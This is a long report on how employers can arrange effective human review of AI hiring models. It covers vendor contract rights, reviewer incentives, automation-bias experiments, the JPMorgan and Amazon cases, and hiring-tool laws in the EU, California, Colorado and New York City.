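JPMorgan's internal reviewers saw staff calculating VaR on spreadsheets and considered the process "error prone", according to CFO magazine's account of the bank's own task force findings. A risk committee still approved the new model, and the bank never automated the calculation. The bank's *CIO Task Force Update* dates the discovery of errors in the model's implementation to early May, when the bank brought back the old model. The new one had been in use for about three months.

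The reviewers were competent enough to see where an error might occur, but the office could keep using the model whether or not anybody acted on their warning. An employer can prevent this by giving a conditional approval an end date. For example, if the vendor has not corrected how its ranker reads two-column CVs by 1 March, the employer must switch the ranker off that day unless the reviewer renews the approval. This gives the people who want the model a reason to press the vendor for the correction.

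The model was only one cause of the loss. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes many breaches of risk limits that staff routinely reported to management, but that were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2013). The subcommittee also found that traders, risk staff and analysts often attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower them. Even a perfect VaR model would have achieved little if managers ignored its warnings or raised the limits.

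Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, notes that the bank's task force described its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with his own conclusions about himself. The Senate's investigation is therefore the better source on who was to blame. The task force's admission about the spreadsheets is more believable because it embarrassed the bank.

A hiring department can also get around a limit by changing the measure. The travel company's original ranker passed 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women, a ratio of 0.75. Suppose the head of recruitment proposes counting only applicants who meet the minimum requirements, which 900 men and 660 women do. The selection rates become 33.3 and 27.3 per cent and the ratio rises to 0.82, just above the four-fifths mark, although no applicant's score has changed. The new definition may be justified, but the reviewer should have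 the power to approve or refuse it and to report both ratios, because otherwise the department she reviews can decide for itself whether it has passed.

### Two hiring models that changed

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Jeffrey Dastin, Reuters, 2018) describes a CV-rating system that Amazon began building in 2014. The system was trained on CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that it was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the software to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways. Executives lost hope in the project, and the team had disbanded by early 2017.

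Amazon stopped its hiring model long before the public knew about it, so outside pressure does not explain the decision. The account of the decision relied on anonymous sources and does not describe an independent reviewer with the power to stop the project. Executives made a business decision to drop a tool that also recommended unqualified people for many jobs. Recruiters had seen the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, so dropping it disrupted little. The case is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer could stop a model that recruiters depend on, though it is a good example of a company finding a fault.

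HireVue, a vendor of video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces in its assessments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an outside campaign group, had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2019. HireVue said it made the change because it had found in its research that visual analysis added little to what it could predict from applicants' words.

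Public criticism and the research probably both contributed to HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis. Critics had made the feature damaging to HireVue's reputation, and the research showed that the company would lose little by dropping it. It is much less clear that critics could have persuaded HireVue to remove a feature that predicted a great deal. HireVue's customers got the change whether or not their own reviewers had ever questioned the feature. They benefited this time, but a vendor can make a bad change in the same way.

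In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023) studied people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These staff struggled to get attention in organisations focused on product launches. Their concerns were hard to express in the metrics the companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They often took a personal risk when they raised a problem.

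In the supervisors' terms, many of these ethics staff had to rely on stature because they had little authority. A reorganisation can quickly erase stature, because a new product manager has no reason to trust a reviewer she has never met, but it leaves a written power to block a launch in place. The study relies on ethics staff's own accounts, which may overstate how stubborn their opponents were, and it did not examine reviewers of hiring models. Still, a reviewer who arrives a week before a ranker launches would recognise the first obstacle.

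### The employer's weak hold on a vendor

These powers work best on people inside the organisation. When an employer buys its ranker, the reviewer can convince the company's managers that the model needs changing and still be unable to change its code. Vendors may also withhold the code, the data and the method. The agencies acknowledged this for banks in 2026, but still expected a bank to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance.

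A model is harder to correct when many employers share it. Suppose a vendor has 400 customers and the travel company asks it to stop using months out of work as an input. Changing the shared model would alter the shortlists of the other 399 employers, which did not request the change, and maintaining a separate version for one customer costs money. The vendor may therefore refuse even if it agrees about the fault, unless it can add a setting that lets each customer switch the input off.

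An employer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Afterwards, recruiters get used to the software and applicant records accumulate in the vendor's system. The reviewer therefore needs to take part in the purchase, when she can ask for five rights in the contract.

The right to *information* covers what the supervisors told banks in 2011 to require from vendors: evidence of how the model was developed, test results, and a clear statement of the model's limitations and where using it may be problematic. For a ranker, the employer should also require a list of the inputs and of the kinds of jobs and applicants in the training data. A vendor that will not hand over documents may let a reviewer read them under a confidentiality agreement.

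*Test access* lets the reviewer submit invented or altered CVs to the version that scores real applicants. A demonstration version is not enough because it may behave differently. The contract should also allow her to export the scores of all applicants, including those rejected, because she cannot calculate a selection rate from a shortlist.

*Notice of changes* requires the vendor to announce an update in advance, for example by 30 days, and let the employer run the old and new versions side by side. A version number on every score would show which version of the model was used to reject each applicant. The vendor may need an exception for urgent security fixes, but those rarely have to change how the model scores people.

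A right to correction needs a deadline and a consequence. A clause such as "The vendor will address concerns about bias" has neither. A stronger clause would require the vendor to investigate a documented fault within 20 days and correct it, switch off the feature or explain its refusal. The employer would owe no fees while it has the ranker suspended.

*Exit* means that the employer can leave without penalty if the vendor refuses, and can take its records in a usable form. This right supports the other four, because a vendor has less reason to respond to a customer that cannot leave. The supervisors also wanted banks to keep as much knowledge of a vendor's model in-house as possible, in case either side ended the contract or the vendor went out of business.

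A small employer may get none of this from a large vendor. Its reviewer can still analyse the company's own applicants and results, compare the ranker with a simple alternative and, where the terms of use allow it, test the model through an ordinary account. She can even detect an update that nobody announced. Suppose she submits the same 100 CVs every month, and repeated runs of an unchanged model vary for each CV with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average score for the whole set should then change between two months by less than

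1.96 × 3 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.8 points

about 95 per cent of the time. A shift of 2 points would be good evidence that something had changed. Since a steady average can hide changes that cancel out, she should also compare the CVs with employment breaks separately.

A reviewer who finds a fault cannot make the vendor repair it, but the employer decides what happens to the scores. It can lower the cut-off for everyone, have recruiters read a wider band of CVs, restrict the ranker to the vacancies where it works, or stop using it. The employer can take any of these steps without the vendor's consent, but each takes recruiters' time, and the reviewer needs enough influence with her managers to get them to commit that time.

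## Incentives to look for faults and report them

The logistics firm's reviewer in the earlier example missed the fault in its ranker because nobody would have rewarded another day's work. A reviewer's incentives are what he gains or loses by finding a fault and reporting it. They include pay and promotion, but also thanks, spare time, the goodwill of colleagues and the embarrassment of missing a fault that is discovered later.

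Independence does not give a reviewer a reason to look for faults. A salaried reviewer with no ties to the vendor earns the same whether or not he discovers that the ranker marks applicants down for employment breaks. The developer who built the ranker is not independent, because she has a stake in its approval, but she may test it harder than anyone else if its failure would end her career.

In the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance, bank supervisors suggested tying pay and performance evaluation directly to the quality of validation and to how critical and unbiased the review was. They also wanted a corporate culture that encourages people to question decisions. For the travel company, evaluation is probably the easiest to change. If a manager asks at every appraisal which tests the reviewer decided against and why, the reviewer has a reason to think about what is missing. Culture is harder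 to change because it depends on whether the head of recruitment responds to a reviewer who delays a launch by thanking her or by no longer inviting her to meetings.

### Why recruiters rarely challenge a ranker that saves them time

The supervisors saw some value in challenge from a model's users, who know the business and want a model that works. A manager who disagrees with a result that affects her may force the developers to justify their assumptions. But the supervisors also thought that challenge from users may be weak, tends not to be comprehensive, and favours the user. An employer therefore may not be able to rely on recruiters to find the ranker's faults without a bonus, even though they use it every day.

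Suppose the travel company judges its recruiters by how many days they take to fill a vacancy. The supervisors expected users to challenge a model weakly when it hardly affects their results, when changing it might hurt their line of business, or when they regard change as expensive or difficult. All three conditions apply to the recruiters, because a wrongly rejected applicant adds no days to a vacancy if the shortlist contains other good people, but retuning the ranker might add several.

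Users also focus on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. Recruiters will report that the ranker takes all night to process CVs, or that it recommends people who live too far away to accept the job. They have little reason to ask whether its scores predict good work, because the quality of a new hire's work becomes visible a year later, in another department.

The supervisors called user challenge asymmetric because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A recruiter will complain the same day if the ranker passes only two people for a vacancy, but she has no reason to complain if it passes 20 suitable people and wrongly drops 30 others. The reviewer will therefore hear about shortlists that are too short, but almost nothing about suitable people missing from the others. The supervisors also warned that users may think model risk is low simply because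 the outcomes look favourable. If the company filled every vacancy in 20 days for a year, that would look to the recruitment department like proof that the ranker works.

The company could judge recruiters partly on how well their hires perform after a year. They would then care more about validity, but only among the people they hired. Rewarding them for each applicant they advance after the ranker rejects them would be riskier, since recruiters could raise the count by overriding the ranker at random. It seems better to give recruiters a quick way to report the faults they notice, and to have someone with a different target look for the ones they miss.

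### When a reviewer speaks up

A reviewer who has found a fault still has to decide whether to report it. A simple model treats this as a comparison of costs. She objects if

*R* + *p* × *L* > *C*

*R* is her reward for reporting the fault, *p* is the chance that it will surface later if she says nothing, *L* is the penalty she would then face for missing it, and *C* is the burden on her of objecting. The units are arbitrary. *C* is seldom zero, because it includes extra work, arguments, damaged relationships and the kind of personal risk that the ethics staff at technology companies ran.

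Suppose a reviewer gets no reward for objecting, objecting means a loss of 10 for her, and the penalty *L* for staying silent about a fault that later surfaces is 50. If the fault has a 10 per cent chance of surfacing, silence has an expected loss of only 5, so she says nothing. She objects only if the chance is above 20 per cent, where the expected loss from silence exceeds 10. Many faults in hiring models are much less likely to surface than that, because rejected applicants rarely learn their scores. Fines and lawsuits may cost the company a great deal, but *L* includes only the consequences for the reviewer herself.

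An employer can change each part of the comparison. Back-checks like those in Gujarat raise *p*. If the company back-checks a quarter of all reviews and each back-check has an 80 per cent chance of catching this kind of fault, the back-checks add a separate 20 per cent chance of discovery. That raises *p* from 10 to 28 per cent, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Protection from retaliation, such as a rule that the head of recruitment has no say in the reviewer's appraisal, lowers *C*. Praise for findings raises *R*.

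| Arrangement | Reward plus expected penalty | Cost of objecting | Reviewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, 10% chance of surfacing | 5 | 10 | Silence |
| Back-checks on a quarter of reviews | 14 | 10 | Objection |
| Protection that cuts the cost to 4 | 5 | 4 | Objection |
| Praise worth 6 | 11 | 10 | Objection |

Each change is enough here, but each has a different weakness. Back-checks achieve nothing if reviewers face no consequences for missing a fault. Protection still leaves a reviewer with little to gain from reporting one. Praise works even for faults that would otherwise never have surfaced, but it also rewards findings that turn out to be wrong, unless whoever gives it waits for the evidence.

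Looking for a fault takes stronger incentives than reporting one. Suppose another day of tests takes 1 unit of the reviewer's effort and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault. The day is worthwhile only if she gains more than 10 from a fault she finds. Her gain is *R* + *pL* − *C*. With no reward and a 30 per cent chance that the fault surfaces, that is 15 − 10, or 5. She would report any fault she came across, but she would not spend the extra day looking. None of the three changes in the table alone would make her look. Together they raise her gain to 6 + 14 − 4, or 16, which makes the extra day worthwhile.

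The penalty has to apply to faults she missed as well as those she knew about and concealed. Otherwise, her safest course is to know as little as possible. But a very large penalty would make her more willing to object without making her any better at telling faulty models from sound ones. If *L* were 500, for example, she would object whenever the chance of trouble exceeded 2 per cent. The employer can avoid most of this by penalising her for skipping an agreed test, but not for a fault that a properly conducted test missed.

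This model leaves out conscience, friendship and professional pride, which can outweigh everything it includes. An employer can still use it to see which part of a reviewer's situation a proposed reform would change.

### Bonuses for defects

Sonderling and Gavoor, quoted in Donoho's article for Duane Morris, propose tying validation staff's bonuses and promotion prospects to "the accuracy and number of defects identified" and to how much risk each defect carries.

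Donoho introduces the proposal by saying that these incentives should rest on the model's validity. An employer should not take this literally, because a reviewer who earned more when a model proved valid would have a reason to find it valid. Paying her for defects instead gives her a reason to find them.

Combining the three criteria partly corrects the weaknesses of each. If the employer paid only for the number of defects, reviewers would report anything. Rewarding accuracy discourages false alarms, and basing pay on the level of risk discourages trivial reports. Whether this works depends on how much each fault pays. Suppose a serious fault takes five days to find and a trivial one, such as an inconsistent date format, takes half a day. In a ten-day review, a reviewer can find two serious faults or 20 trivial ones. A serious fault must therefore pay more than ten times as much as a trivial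 one to give her a financial reason to look for it.

But such a large difference gives the reviewer and the developer a reason to argue about severity. If a trivial finding pays €50 and a serious one €600, the reviewer gains €550 by getting a trivial finding reclassified as serious, while the developer may want it classified as trivial to protect his reputation. The employer can settle part of the dispute in advance by defining severity as the number of applicants whose result would change. When the travel company removed months out of work from its ranker, 20 fewer men and 20 more women passed, so the fault had affected at least 40 people. A date-format error might appear in every record without changing anyone's result. But a ranker that uses the wrong measure of performance may be seriously flawed even though nobody can yet say whom it should have passed. In such cases, the employer needs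 someone whose pay does not depend on the answer to decide how severe the fault is.

Developers may also become hostile. When each fault they admit earns a reviewer money, they have less reason to mention weaknesses they know about, and the reviewer loses one of her best sources of information. In the model's terms, the bonus raises *R* but may raise *C* as well. An employer can reduce the conflict by not penalising developers for faults found before launch and holding them responsible for those that appear afterwards, which would give them a reason to want a thorough review.

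Bonuses for recorded defects also reward reviewers for delaying their reports. A reviewer who notices a bad input while the developer is still designing the ranker can mention it informally, but then nobody will record a defect. If she waits for the formal review, she gets a bonus and the developer has to redo months of work. Her pay also falls as the models improve, even though she may work just as hard.

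Paying for methods that work is one way to avoid several of these problems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment where people recruited online checked an AI assistant's answers. The researchers planned to have a second AI assistant imitate each person's way of checking on a different set of questions. They told one group that they would pay a £6 bonus if this raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and told the other group only that they would let them know if it did. Both groups could also earn recognition through a place in a pool of "super-contributors" for later studies, so they differed only in the promise of money.

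Under this scheme, a reviewer earns nothing for a long list of trivial objections. An employer could also reward a reviewer whose test finds faults when colleagues apply it to other hiring models. It could plant faults in some models too, so that a reviewer of good models still has something to find. However, reviewers paid for finding planted faults may learn to look only for the kinds their employer usually plants.

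### How bank supervisors wanted control staff paid

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, which all the federal banking agencies adopted in June 2010, addresses how to pay people who check the work of others. It blames badly designed bonuses for part of the financial crisis and warns that they can lead employees to give control staff inaccurate or incomplete information. Recruiters whose bonuses depend on fast hiring have a similar reason to send the reviewer a flattering selection of records, so the reviewer should get the applicant data directly from the system.

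The guidance advises banks not to base control staff's bonuses substantially on the financial performance of the units they review. The bonuses should depend primarily on whether staff meet their own function's objectives, such as adherence to internal controls. Banks should also pay enough to attract and keep qualified people. Under this advice, the travel company would not give the reviewer a bonus that rises with the savings from the ranker. It could give her one for completing the planned tests, explaining her findings clearly and checking that somebody had acted on them.

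Both this guidance and the 2011 guidance on models tie pay to how well control staff do their work, while Sonderling and Gavoor tie it to the faults those staff find. A reviewer who spends ten careful days on a sound ranking model would be paid well under the supervisors' approach but poorly under a defect bonus. However, quality is harder to judge than defects are to count, and a manager who cannot judge it may reward the longest report. For most employers, a sensible compromise would be to base most of the reward on quality, using back-checks as evidence, and add a modest bonus for finding serious faults.

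Removing a formal conflict of interest may not remove all the pressure on control staff. The Federal Reserve's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011) examined 25 large banking organisations and reported that they had done much of the necessary work on control staff's pay. Control staff were usually judged on their oversight duties. Some firms no longer paid their bonuses from the pool of money set aside for a business line, and used a separate pool instead. The reviewers had little concern about bonuses from a firm-wide pool, because one control decision usually has little effect on it.

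But some of the firms also based bonuses partly on *360-degree reviews*, in which people from around the organisation assess an employee. The Federal Reserve saw a risk that these reviews could let business lines influence the pay of the people who checked them, even without any formal link to financial results. It recommended clear policies, documented reasons for adjustments based on judgement, and checks by internal audit. A head of recruitment who has just lost the use of a ranking model for a month because of a reviewer's findings should probably not contribute to that reviewer's assessment.

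The 2010 guidance also describes *deferral*, in which a bank pays part of a bonus later and reduces it if the results turn out badly. It was meant for people who take risks, but an employer could adapt it for reviewers by holding back part of a bonus until a year of applicant data has come in. The Federal Reserve thought deferral might work especially well for risks that are hard to measure in advance, though it may not work for employees on lower pay. It would also tempt reviewers to hide their own mistakes, because a reviewer who discovers in March that she missed a fault in January could lose the bonus by reporting it. The employer should therefore let reviewers keep the money when they report their own mistakes.

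### Experiments on accountability

An employer can also hold people accountable for their decisions without paying them more. The best-known tests of whether this reduces automation bias used simulated cockpits in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes 80 students who watched gauges and a map while steering. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the instruments were always accurate but the aid could make mistakes.

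The students with the aid did slightly better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, but their errors were concentrated where the aid failed. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, although the instruments showed the right answer. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82 per cent of its recommendations were right when 94 per cent were. Telling people that a tool makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make them check it.

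In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites that experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with automated systems.

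Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that the accountability they imposed on pilots in a flight simulation made no significant difference. In an analysis after the experiment, pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checks. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise describe their results in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable. An employer that adds "accountable for AI outcomes" to a job description should not assume that this will make anyone feel accountable.

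The cockpit experiments are more relevant to a recruiter who checks a model's recommendations than to a reviewer who tests the model. Even for recruiters, they apply only partly, because a recruiter, unlike the pilots, has no instrument that is always right. Pilots also know that lives depend on them, so a researcher's demand for an explanation may have made little difference. It might have more effect on a recruiter whose employer has never asked about the people she rejected. For a reviewer, the nearest equivalent is knowing that an expert will ask her to justify her choice of tests. That seems likely to help, but the experiments did not test it.

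Recent work on AI supports paying attention to the workplace but does not establish what to change. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, cites psychological research suggesting that automation bias has motivational and organisational causes as well as design-related ones. The employer using the system controls the motivational and organisational causes, so it cannot leave them to its vendor. Payments in experiments also do a poor job of reproducing workplace incentives. In the University of Washington's study of CV screening, for example, no participant had a promotion at stake. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) treats the design of such payments as a research problem in its own right.

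### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Some organisations try to get criticism by appointing a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against a proposal whether or not she believes the objections. The role gives her a reason to speak and some protection, since everyone knows that objecting is her job. It may also make her easier to ignore. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people playing this role with people who sincerely disagreed. The sincere dissenters stimulated more thinking in others, and the paper concluded that role-playing has difficulty reproducing the effect of real disagreement.

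A reviewer of a hiring model, like a devil's advocate, is assigned to object. But she doesn't have to argue for anything she disbelieves, and much of her case consists of measurements. An impact ratio of 0.75 doesn't depend on the sincerity of the person who calculated it, and a second analyst can check it. The experiment therefore has little bearing on such findings. It is more relevant when the reviewer argues that an employment break has nothing to do with the job, or that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance, because then she has to persuade people to reconsider something they believe.

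A bonus for each defect found could weaken a reviewer's arguments. If the head of recruitment knows that she earns €600 for each serious finding, he can dismiss her doubts about employment breaks as a way to make money. This is harder if her bonus depends on the quality of the whole review.

The employer could instead look for people who already have doubts, such as a recruiter who has complained about the ranker for months. Her disagreement is real, and she may know which applicants to look at first. She might also be so sure the ranker is bad that she ignores evidence in its favour, so she would be better suited to providing evidence than to judging the ranker. The reviewer can ask her what she has seen, turn it into tests that the ranker could pass or fail, and credit her in the report if she was right.

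## What the law asks of human reviewers

Employers can mostly choose whether to arrange effective challenge of their hiring models. The laws on automated hiring deal mainly with the review of decisions about individual candidates, and some apply only where no person checks the model's recommendations. New York City requires a yearly calculation for the model as a whole, but does not require the employer to act on the result.

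The table compares five sets of rules with the four conditions, as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Competence | Independence | Influence | Incentives | Level of review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence and training | No | Authority and support | No | Candidate for the employer's overseer, model for the vendor | Hiring duties start 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 and guidance | Competence to change the decision | No | Authority to change the decision | No | Candidate | In force |
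| California privacy rules | Ability to interpret the output | No | Authority to change the decision | No | Mainly candidate | Start 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Training and information | Not in the statute | Authority to override | No | Candidate | Starts 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | Yes | No | No | Model | In force |

None of these laws covers all four conditions, and none gives reviewers an incentive to look hard for faults. Four of them require competence and influence over a single decision. New York City's law requires only independence. An employer could comply with every law in the table and still have nobody on staff with the competence, independence and influence to get its ranker changed.

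### European Union law

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It divides duties between the *provider*, usually the vendor, and the *deployer*, which is the employer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias may not achieve much on its own.

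Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is close to what bank supervisors in 2011 meant by competence and influence. The article does not require independence, so a head of recruitment could oversee the candidate-ranking model she bought.

The Act gives most model-level review to the vendor, which it calls the provider. The provider has to manage risks, examine its data for bias, test accuracy and correct a system that breaks the rules. For hiring software, it normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. The employer has to monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The Act gives this power to the employer as an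 organisation, so a reviewer who wants a system suspended still has to persuade whoever runs the company.

Language models make these duties harder to meet. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions a provider can answer. They considered a screening tool that relies on another company's language model. The tool's provider is legally responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate it. Punzi and colleagues argue that the employer then lacks this information too, and may struggle to oversee the tool meaningfully. The employer's overseers can hardly understand limitations that the provider does not know about.

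Employers have some time to prepare. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for hiring software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

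Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone give the ranker's list token approval. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the example of the 1,000 applications, a recruiter who reads the 200 shortlisted CVs may meet this standard for those 200. Nobody has considered the other 800, so their rejections look solely automated.

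Even if a recruiter opens every file, a court may still treat the ranker's scoring as an automated decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An employer whose recruiters almost never depart from the ranker's scores could face the same argument.

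### California and Colorado

New rules in both states start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*), but they cover very different sets of tools.

California's privacy regulator wrote its rules under the state's consumer privacy law, so they apply only to businesses that law covers. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

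These are reasonable standards for a recruiter, but the rules stop applying to a tool once its reviewers meet them. If the travel company had qualified people read every application alongside its score, it would owe applicants none of the notices or choices the rules provide, however badly the ranker worked. For a fully automated tool, the rules come closer to requiring review of the model itself. The employer need not let applicants opt out if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Someone would have to test the model to know whether it meets the last two conditions.

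Donoho's 2025 checklist for Duane Morris relies on Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have required employers to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of their hiring tools. These provisions were the closest Colorado came to requiring model-level review from employers, but the state repealed the act before it took effect. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that the replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops both requirements and the general duty of care.

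The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. Adding a recruiter does not take a ranking tool outside the law, although it can in California. But the law exempts a tool that only summarises information for a person and produces no score or inference that influences the decision. A language model that summarises CVs could be exempt, even if it sometimes leaves out a certificate the job requires.

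An employer has to tell applicants that it uses such a tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role and how to find out more, including the tool's name and version. The applicant can then ask for *meaningful human review*. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available primary evidence, which in hiring would include the CV, and not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors.

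That last requirement concerns what the reviewer does, while most of the others concern her qualifications and powers. It will be hard to enforce. If she agrees with the ranker in 95 cases out of 100, she may be approving its results without thinking, or the ranker may have been right 95 times.

The statute does not require the human reviewer to be independent. In August, the state's Department of Law published draft rules that would have added this requirement. According to Ogletree, an employment law firm, the draft called for an "independent reviewer" who, whenever feasible, was neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. But National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) notes that the department changed its standards for reviewers in October. Summaries of the August text are therefore no longer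 reliable.

The right to review is also limited to what is "commercially reasonable". Under rules the department adopted on 19 November, an employer that refuses a review on this ground needs specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Relevant factors include the cost, the possible harm to the applicant and whether qualified people are available. If 40 of the 800 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the employer would need ten hours, which it could hardly call unreasonable. These reviews might help some of the 40 applicants, but they would not be a review of the model.

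The duties Colorado places on vendors give more help to a reviewer who wants to examine the model itself. Vendors must disclose a tool's known limitations, known inappropriate uses and the categories of its training data, and must notify employers of material updates. These duties resemble two of the rights an employer might otherwise have to negotiate, the right to information and the right to notice of changes. The statute does not require vendors to correct faults, hand over test results or let employers run their own tests.

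Enforcement will probably begin slowly. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and until 2030 he must generally give a business 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first financial year, when the law will be in effect for only six months, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the department's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He objects that such a statement does not bind the department later and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

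A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement further. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption, or until 17 December, to file a motion asking a federal court to block the law. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

### New York City's bias audits

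New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test of whether a legal duty to examine hiring models improves them, because the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. The travel company's own validation unit would fail this test. An outside consultant would usually pass, even if the vendor chose and paid him. The law therefore allows the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. It also does not require the auditor to know anything about selection or statistics.

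The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer publishes these figures with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the number of applicants. The audit does not cover age, disability or validity.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses a *scoring rate* instead of a selection rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can make a ranker look fairer than it is, because few employers interview everyone in the top half. The travel company's original ranker passed 30 per cent of men and 22.5 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. If men's and women's scores are normally distributed with the same spread, about 541 of the 1,000 men and 359 of the 800 women would score above the median, giving scoring rates of 54.1 and 44.9 per cent. The published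 ratio would then be 0.83, which is above the four-fifths mark, although the ratio at the company's actual cut-off is below it.

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 and keeps using its ranker has complied with Local Law 144, although the figure might help an applicant who sues for discrimination.

Few employers publish the audit summary or the notice to applicants that the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for both. They found 18 audits (4.6 per cent of employers) and 13 notices (3.3 per cent).

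These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this definition, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its recruiters have the final say. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The definition also gives employers a reason to put a recruiter between the ranker and the decision, whether or not the recruiter improves the decision.

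Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The models may have been good, or employers may have corrected them first. But an employer with a poor result could also have decided that the law did not apply to it, so the published audits are a poor guide to hiring models in general.

The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in about two years. Staff on the city's helpline misdirected 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

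*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, which could exceed half a million dollars in a year. The penalties would matter if employers expected to pay them, but a department that waits for complaints will rarely find the employers that publish nothing, because applicants who have never heard of the tool won't complain about it.

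### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private lawsuits can also make employers and vendors pay for a faulty model. The most important American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, over personnel software that more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley claims that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its software considers only qualifications.

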